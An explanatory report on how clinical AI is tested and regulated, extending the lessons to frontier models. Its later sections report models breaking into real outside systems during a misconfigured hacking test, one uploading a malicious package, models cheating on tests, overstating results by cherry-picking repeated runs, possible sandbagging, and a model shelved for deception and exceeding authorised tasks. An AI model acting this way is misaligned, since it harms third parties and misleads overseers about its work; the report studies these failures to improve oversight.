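The gap can also be small when the models themselves perform poorly. For the choice of where to seek care, it was only about 12 points, but the models were often wrong even on their own, which a developer could see without a user study.

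### Staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose a form, called a BenchmarkCard, for stating a benchmark's assumptions. The benchmark's designers record who wrote the questions, whether each question contains all the necessary facts, whether the exchange has one message or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome they measured. A hospital then notes which of these conditions hold in its own clinics. On the card for the Oxford test questions, four of the five conditions fail in use and the other holds only partly. Nobody has yet shown that such cards change what hospitals buy.

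The researchers also propose testing in stages:

1. Run the benchmark and compare its card with the planned use.
2. Collect a sample of real questions or conversations.
3. Measure how much performance falls on them, and improve the model if the fall is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how much evidence already exists.
5. Run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the important ones that lack evidence.

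An obvious objection is cost. Raman and colleagues reply that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples. This is true for large effects but less so for small ones, as the usual formula for comparing two percentages shows:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of cases in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 95% to 83% takes about 100 questions of each kind. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 430, so finding no difference after 50 questions is very weak evidence that none exists.

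### What tests on stored records can and cannot show

The easiest precaution is to build a model on older records and test it on newer ones. This exposes gradual change, but only change that has already happened. Google Flu Trends passed such a test because the winter held back for testing resembled the earlier ones. A harder test would use the most unusual period in the records.

External validation takes more work because another hospital must share its data or run the model itself, and the two sides have to agree on which patients had the disease. It would have exposed the first Epic Sepsis Model's poor performance, but it can miss a shortcut that works at every hospital, such as detecting a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it. Testing at one outside hospital is also not enough. The second Epic model did much better at some health systems than at others, so a buyer who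 saw only the best result would have expected too much.

Comparing a system with a simple baseline, such as the latest official flu figure or the name of the hospital, shows what people could have worked out without it. An analyst can often run this comparison in an afternoon. For a sepsis alarm, the right baseline is the doctor's own suspicion, which is harder to extract from records but can be estimated from the times of the doctor's orders. A system that beats the baseline adds information, though staff may still have no use for it.

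### Silent trials

A silent trial comes after testing on stored records and before clinical use. The hospital connects the model to its live records and saves each prediction with the time it was made, but hides the predictions from staff. After the patients are discharged, reviewers decide which of them had the condition, and analysts compare those diagnoses with the saved predictions.

A blood result recorded at 9:00 may not have reached the software until 11:00, so a test on stored records would give the model that result two hours early. A silent trial runs the model on live data without showing anyone its predictions, so they cannot change the treatment or the recorded diagnosis. The trial exposes such delays. It also shows managers how many alarms to expect per shift and how many would arrive before a doctor had acted.

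The trial does not need to be long. To measure sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 100 patients with the condition. At Michigan, where about 7% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, that would take about 1,500 hospitalisations, or two weeks at the rate in the 2018–19 study. A hospital a tenth of the size would need four or five months. The technical connection and the reviewers' time are probably the larger expense.

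Silent trials cannot show whether or how well staff would respond to an alarm. They also withhold correct warnings from patients who might have benefited, which is a good reason to keep the trials short. They do not suit chatbots, because a conversation needs visible replies.

### Tests with users and patients

User testing can be cheap. Participants in the Oxford trial received only about £2,900 in total, although the researchers' time must have cost far more. Watching a few nurses photograph patients would have cost even less and would probably have revealed the problem with rejected images. But volunteers are not ill, and a short test cannot show whether staff will still use a tool after five months.

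Showing that a system improves patients' health takes a large randomised trial. By the formula above, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%, and about 13,500 to detect a fall from 10% to 9%. A trial that randomises clinicians instead of patients needs even more, because one clinician's patients tend to have similar results.

Trials also take time. The Kenyan trial's results came out almost a year after the last patients enrolled. The digital medicine society DiMe warns in a report that many systems in the published literature no longer reflect what is in use. Even a large trial can miss rare harms, or benefits that appear after it ends.

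A hospital can sometimes randomise at little extra cost once the software is running, as MetroHealth did with its sepsis alerts.

Monitoring after release catches changes that could not have been found by testing earlier. It works best when the true figures are available soon, as they were for flu. If the errors in Google's flu estimates had been independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of ten overestimates in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. Errors carried over from week to week, so the company would have needed a longer run to be sure the estimates were biased, but the overestimates continued for about two years.

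Hospital alarms are harder to monitor because a correct alarm looks false in the records if a nurse responds and prevents the emergency. It is also unclear who should do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that vendors should make sure their products keep working but that "that's not always happening." Monitoring may also detect a fault only after it has harmed some patients.

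### Can better benchmarks replace these tests?

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should only identify candidates. In *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, they write that benchmarks "fundamentally cannot establish deployment readiness". The version of their abstract titled *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* says only that benchmarks "often tell us very little" about it.

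The milder claim is easier to defend because models' exam rankings correlate moderately with their rankings on clinical tasks. The stronger claim is right if readiness includes what staff and patients do with the models' output.

Alaa and colleagues want to improve benchmarks by checking whether their scores predict performance on real cases. Hospitals could do this much as psychologists check whether a depression questionnaire agrees with psychiatrists' diagnoses. To demonstrate, the researchers matched each question in the MedQA exam benchmark to ten hospital notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the doctor's plan. Then they compared seven models' accuracy on the questions and on the notes.

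The table shows four of the models. The last column was calculated from the published figures, on the assumption that every question counted equally.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, exam question right | Real cases, exam question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
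| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct answer on similar real cases, because the fourth column is not much higher than the third. Comparing the fourth column with the last is more informative. PMY MedLlama was five times as accurate on matching cases when its exam answer was correct, while GPT-4's accuracy was almost the same either way. Exam answers therefore helped predict accuracy on real cases for some models but hardly at all for others.

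GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which lowered its score. All the models are now old, and two patients whose notes mention the same drug may otherwise have little in common. The experiment is better evidence that hospitals can validate benchmarks than that MedQA is worthless.

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such checks themselves and publish only the results, so that patients' records stay private. Researchers could then rank benchmarks by how well they predict real performance. The plan is attractive because most researchers cannot install a model in a hospital, and a validated benchmark would be quick and cheap to reuse.

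Test questions that resemble clinical practice still need to be validated. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 benchmarks, found that leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests that imitate clinical work, and concluded that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness. But the two kinds of test use different scales, so the lower scores may only mean that the newer tests are harder or stricter. A model that later scores 90% on the newer tests may not help patients.

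Harder questions can still reveal weaknesses. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed exam questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". Some models' accuracy fell by more than a third, although the questions required the same medical reasoning as before.

Other researchers would keep benchmarks but drop the single score. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* recommends reporting separate results for different abilities. Cabitza and Dragoni (2026), in *Clinical Deployability*, propose a dashboard that also covers safety in use, fit with daily work and accountability. They have not yet applied it in clinics.

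A benchmark could perhaps replace some trials if it became a reliable proxy for patient outcomes. Drug regulators sometimes accept a measure such as blood pressure in place of strokes, but only after evidence links the two. For medical language models, researchers would need many trials in which higher benchmark scores went with healthier patients. Hardly any such trials exist, as the count that Rudzicz cites shows. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers may train models to do well on it, which can break the link between scores and patient health.

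Large trials are slow and expensive, which is a strong reason not to require one for every new version of a model. It is a much weaker reason to skip silent trials and user tests, which can be done in weeks. A sensible compromise would be to run these shorter tests for each major version and reserve large trials for new uses where an error could do serious harm. A trial of an older version would still be useful to the extent that its result depended on the staff's routine rather than on the model.

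### Clearance by similarity

US regulators seldom required tests that would have caught these failures. Most medical AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the earlier device was cleared based on a test on stored images, the new one may need little more than a similar test.

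*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations by June 2026. Of these, 96.2% went through 510(k), 2.5% through De Novo (for devices with no predecessor) and 1.3% through premarket approval (for higher-risk devices). About three-quarters of all authorisations were for radiology.

Little published evidence supports these devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the public summaries of 717 radiology devices authorised by June 2024. Only 5% of the summaries described a prospective test, and 8% described a test in which a person worked with the software. Experience with older mammography software had already shown the need to test software together with the people who use it.

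*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 devices that found no clinical performance study for 24% of them and unpublished studies for another 44%. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. The article also reports that devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. Companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways, so the missing tests may not fully explain the recalls.

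*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers devices authorised by December 2025. The study used automated searches and the trial links in FDA summaries, so it could have missed some trials, but even ten times as many tested devices would be only about 2% of the total. Many of the devices also do modest jobs, such as sharpening a scan, for which a trial measuring patients' health would be excessive.

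### Software that the rules exempt

Some software needs no clearance at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support programs from the legal definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
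3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

For years it was unclear how these conditions applied to hospital alarms. In 2022 the agency said programs that predict sepsis or deterioration should count as devices, TechTarget reported. Epic had released its first sepsis model four years earlier.

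The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026. Its commissioner said the change would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), who quote the commissioner in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment first. The next day, the FDA withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (JD Supra, *Deregulation on the Menu*).

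Previously, a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third condition. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The table shows how staff applied the rules in the FDA's public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

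| Software | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that analyses scans | Regulated device | It processes images |
| Sepsis alarm | Regulated device | It gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Estimate of future heart risk for a doctor | No enforcement | One estimate is appropriate, and the doctor has time to check it |
| Estimate of heart risk in the next 24 hours | Regulated device | The doctor lacks time to check it |
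| Language model that advises a doctor | May be exempt | It depends on whether the doctor can review the basis |
| Program that advises patients | Not exempt under these conditions | The user is not a health professional |

The fourth condition is sensible but may be hard to satisfy. Watson for Oncology displayed medical studies beside its recommendations, yet its advice came from the judgement of a few doctors. Language models can also give correct answers with invented reasons. A doctor can compare the advice with the cited evidence, but this does not show how the software arrived at that advice. The briefing contained no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that doctors can independently review the basis for the advice.

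MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority, even though many people ask them about their health.

### Plans for generative AI

As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In 2025 a decision-support tool called Prof. Valmed became the first language model approved in Europe as a moderate-risk medical device, according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*.

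The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 on how it might regulate generative devices. One idea is a "competency-based assessment" modelled on how doctors qualify, through exams, supervision and public reporting. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes it as benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation.

The agency uses benchmarks because generative software has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. But medical exams were designed for people, and a doctor who passes one also has years of supervised practice. Much will therefore depend on what the agency accepts as clinical confirmation, because a study of stored cases would not test the assumptions about outcomes.

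The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but it would rely more on testing after sale, the stage at which it is least clear who is responsible. A pilot called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation.

Hundreds of patients, providers and companies sent the FDA comments on regulating generative AI in medical devices, Reuter reported on 3 November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious its errors would be. The Chamber warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to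 useful tools. AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), but the rules for generative devices were still unsettled in November.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

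### Why buyers did not insist on better tests

Hospitals could have demanded stronger evidence without waiting for a regulator, though secrecy was one obstacle. Google never published its search terms, and Epic's first sepsis model had been available for three years before outside researchers published a validation.

But secrecy explains only part of the delay. The Michigan researchers could test the model without knowing how it worked, because the hospital already had the model's scores and the patients' records. Other large customers could have made the same comparison. Secrecy is a greater obstacle to explaining and repairing a fault than to finding one, especially when a device maker builds on another company's language model and cannot inspect it. The FDA has suggested that developers of such models could send it confidential files about them.

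Commercial incentives probably mattered more. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) applies the investor Charlie Munger's maxim that incentives determine outcomes to how healthcare evaluates, regulates and pays for AI. The fee Medicare paid for mammography software was one such incentive, and marketing was another for at least one of Watson's customers.

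Vendors have little reason to commission a study that could hurt sales, as an IBM executive acknowledged about Watson. Handler notes that market forces may also push companies to judge products for patients by simulations or usage. A company can collect those figures quickly, and a popular chatbot will look good on them even if its users choose the wrong care.

When one hospital pays to test a product, every other customer benefits from the results. Suppose a validation study costs $100,000 and would save each of the Epic model's 170 customers $5,000 in wasted staff time. Together they would save $850,000, but a customer that paid for the whole study would lose $95,000. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to run the study, and a small hospital may have no staff who could do it.

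Customers could overcome this by sharing the cost, or an insurer could pay extra only for systems with prospective evidence. Zhang and colleagues call for policy changes of this general kind, to align incentives with clinical evaluation. Medicare would have done better to tie its mammography fee to such evidence than to use alone. But this condition would favour large companies that can afford studies, unless the insurer helped to pay for them.

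## What do the clinical cases imply for testing frontier models before release?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, also rely heavily on benchmarks, and they mostly decide for themselves when a product is ready. A sepsis alarm does one job, but a frontier model may write software, prove theorems or help someone break into a computer. A test before release can therefore ask very different things:

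1. What can the model do under favourable conditions?
2. How reliably does it do this in ordinary use?
3. What happens to the people who use it, and to others it affects?

The clinical cases mainly provide evidence about models' reliability and their effects on people. Google's eye-screening model could read retinas but rejected many of the photographs that Thai nurses took, and chatbots that could identify the right condition did not help the public identify it. The cases provide less evidence about what models can do. They show that a high score may come from a shortcut or a memorised answer, but not that frontier models are generally less capable than their scores suggest.

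### Where benchmark gains carried over

Benchmark gains have carried over most clearly in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier. Its successor Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

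OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which gave some reason to distrust these scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI could see every problem but not every solution, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Chance could explain both differences, and the check covers only GPT-5.4 Pro.

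Unsolved problems provide better evidence because they have no answer key to memorise. An AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology. GeekRadar reported that the main result had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In mathematics the benchmark and the real task are nearly the same, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who reads it, and nobody has to describe a symptom, take a clear photograph or follow advice.

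AI also seems to be speeding up work inside at least one AI company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic in 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. "Improvement" here largely means doing better on tasks with clear answers, so the finding does not establish how much more useful the models became.

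### Software that passes its tests

Raman and colleagues contrast healthcare with "sandboxable" domains such as coding, where testers can run a model's output in isolation and see whether it works. The contrast is useful but overstated, because professional software also has to satisfy the people who maintain it.

SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, gives models real problem reports from public software projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which code a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy, but others did not solve the problem or broke something else in the program.

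Maintainers can be too strict, so METR also gave them human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted got an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the automated ones.

The automated test is a proxy outcome, like an expert's approval of a care plan. But METR does not think the result shows a basic limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise a fix after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better.

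A more direct way to measure usefulness is to time people at work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The effect is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1, so a negative figure means AI saved time. The table also includes METR's follow-up study, which began in August 2025.

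| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | – |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | – |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | – |
| Measured in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, yet the developers believed AI had saved them time. Health workers in Nigeria similarly said a language model had helped in nearly every visit, but physicians who examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

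The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so the developers probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would. Becker and colleagues also warn against using the result to predict what later models will do.

The follow-up, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, suggests that AI had begun to save time, but METR (2026) considers the result unreliable. Many people did not want to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI.

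Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to half an hour without affecting the rest. AI would then reduce the average time across all ten by 30%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the trial will show no benefit. The true time savings were therefore probably larger than the measured ones, though nobody knows by how much.

Time may also be the wrong measure if AI leads people to take on different work. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they created with AI as well as how much faster they worked. The question about value is sensible, but the answers are self-reported, and the first trial showed how wrong such reports can be.

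### Research and laboratory work

Research is harder to score automatically than code because nobody knows in advance which idea will work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, then compared the results with a recent method that humans had devised and the models had not seen.

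GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The researchers lowered that figure to 15% after adjusting for the method's slower speed and for the part of the gain that came from choosing among near-identical runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' reports overstated the results. The models had repeated almost the same training run several times and kept good results, even though they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Google Flu Trends' developers ran a similar risk when they searched millions of terms for a good match, although they at least tested their choice on a later winter.

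The test involved one human method, so it is weak evidence of how often models could make discoveries in general. But newer models that already knew of the method also did not fully match its result, which suggests that both thinking of the idea and carrying out the experiments were difficult.

METR found a similar difference between tasks with clear answers and tasks that need judgement. In its November 2026 update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the update found that the models were still improving very quickly at some tasks,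 so weak judgement does not mean progress has stopped.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance in daily research is very large. He compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time with figures from inside two companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the error in METR's measurements, because Naam converted scores from a different index into METR's scale. The tasks employees give models may also differ from those in the benchmark.

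Testing whether a model helps people do laboratory work matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a model that makes difficult biology easier could help someone do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did laboratory work with either language models or only the internet. The group with models was not significantly more likely to complete all the tasks, although it did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The models' high scores on written biology questions therefore did not lead to a large, clear advantage in the laboratory. But few people in either group completed all the tasks, so the trial could have missed a modest effect, and it tested models from 2025.

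### When the test conditions are not what they seem

A hospital can safely test an alarm by hiding its output from staff. Testers can't do this with an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer, because its actions are its output. They instead run the agent in an isolated copy of the setting, which is safe only if the isolation works.

In 2026, testers measuring Claude models' hacking skills told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In four incidents, the models broke into real outside systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

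Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what it wants of its models, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The false instruction was partly to blame, since a simulation would be expected to look real too. But users also give models mistaken information, so a model that ignores strong evidence against its instructions could be dangerous outside a test. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

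These models treated a real system as a test. A model could also recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, or hide an ability that might delay its release. The older medical systems had no close equivalent of this problem, because an X-ray classifier gives the same answer to the same image whether or not anyone is testing it.

One safeguard is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR used another AI to do this when it evaluated GPT-5. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). This method depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behaviour. Medical models have sometimes given correct answers with invented explanations, so the absence of suspicious reasoning is reassuring but not conclusive.

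### Where the analogy is weaker

A medical device usually has one intended use, so researchers know whom to recruit and what to measure. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its developer cannot run a trial for each. The developer has to focus testing on the uses that are most common or could do the most harm, and some important uses will become apparent only after release.

A frontier model may also have so many users that very rare failures matter. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is:

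highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 test conversations without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 30,000 serious failures. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, which the clinical cases give good reason to doubt.

Frontier models also change before trials such as the Kenyan one can finish. Even Epoch's much shorter experiment was out of date before its report was ready, because companies had released newer models. An old result can still be useful if it depended mainly on people's habits and not on the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* warns that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance faster than people can measure them and assess the risks.

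Most of the famous medical systems looked better in tests than in use. The most important difference with frontier models is that a test can also understate a model's abilities. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a public set of tasks from the ARC reasoning benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the test software was changed. The official software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older actions too.

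Overly strict marking can have the same effect. OpenAI notes that automated tests in coding benchmarks may reject a valid fix because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR found such a rejection in only one of the 27 problems it checked on SWE-bench Verified, so this error may be rare on some benchmarks.

If a company sells a model as a medical adviser, an inflated score can harm people who rely on the model. If the company is testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a score that is too low is more dangerous, because the company may release the model without enough protection. Companies like high scores for usefulness, but a low score for dangerous ability makes a release easier to defend. Evaluators of dangerous abilities should therefore try hard to get the best performance out of a model, even if ordinary users never would.

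A trial that finds no significant effect means something different when testing a frontier model for risk than when testing a hospital tool for benefit. A hospital can reasonably decide not to buy a tool that shows no clear benefit, but a small trial that finds no clear increase in people's ability to do harm with a model may have missed a real one.

### Independent testing

Outsiders can test a released frontier model without the developer's help, much as the Michigan researchers tested the first Epic Sepsis Model. Before release, they can test it only if the developer gives them access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.

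Outside evaluators' access to a model can be extensive. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version described as "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. A version without the usual restrictions is valuable because refusals can hide what a model can do. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. In the IDx-DR eye-screening trial, by contrast, an outside firm prevented the manufacturer from accessing the data until they were final.

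Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's study of its research. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company was concerned, legitimately, that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state when Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's own findings depended on it. Readers could see that evidence was missing, but they had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

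An outside review can be worthwhile even under these conditions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A buyer or regulator who had only Anthropic's report would not have known about this disagreement.

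### Staged release, user studies and incident reports

A company can limit the damage from an undetected fault by releasing a model to a few users first. OpenAI did this in June 2026, when it gave early access to GPT-5.6 Sol to what it called "trusted partners" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). OpenAI acknowledged in its safety document that the model sometimes cheated. A staged release resembles the pilot at RWJBarnabas, where one hospital found that an alarm was too sensitive before ten others adopted it.

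Releasing a model to trusted partners first works only if the developer watches for problems and is willing to stop the release. A developer that lets people download the model itself cannot recall the copies. Trusted partners are also likely to be more skilled than the public and less likely to misuse the model, so a first month without problems is weak evidence about how a general release would go.

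User studies would fill a different gap. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, examined 28 cases in fields including healthcare, education, software and law, and argue that developers should measure what a system does for its users instead of only the quality of its output. They define its utility as a change in what a person can do:

utility = ability after using the system − ability before

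The "before" figure can also be what the person would have achieved at the same time without help, which a control group measures. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend testing people again after taking the system away, because a student or programmer may do better with AI but lose skills they still need. They also want separate results for different groups of users, since a good average can hide harm to some groups.

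The clinical cases show that these problems occur in several fields, but not how common they are, because the cases were chosen to illustrate failures. Taking every proposed measurement for every use of a general model would be impractical. A more practical starting point would be to repeat the design of the Oxford chatbot trial for each major model, using tasks where mistakes can do serious harm, such as seeking medical advice or handling private data, although such a study could not detect very rare harms.

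Reports of incidents after release can reveal rare harms, and reports from inside companies can reveal faults in the tests themselves. Anthropic's account of its hacking tests gave other developers a specific mistake to look for, a supposedly isolated system that was connected to the internet. Under voluntary reporting, a company that looks carefully for problems and publishes everything may appear less safe than one that does not look. Incident counts are therefore a poor way to compare companies unless the companies follow the same reporting rules and someone can check that they do.

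### Release decisions and promised audits

Tests before release can change a company's decision to release a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

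This is a better outcome than IBM's decision to keep selling Watson for Oncology while its own staff called the advice "often inaccurate". It shows that at least one developer will give up a planned release because of a behaviour test, not just an ability test. The test's accuracy is still unproven, because nobody can observe how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved in public use, and outsiders cannot tell how many models with similar faults passed.

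On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are to choose auditors before those standards are set.

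An audit may also fail to examine whether a model is safe. The audit of MD Anderson's cancer project covered contracts and purchasing but not the technology. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI company followed its testing procedure without establishing that the procedure would detect a dangerous model. To establish that, the auditor would need access to the model and the test results, including unpublished ones, and enough expertise to challenge the company's interpretation of them.

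### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the news outlet Transformer (December 2026), reports that all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other respects:

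| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

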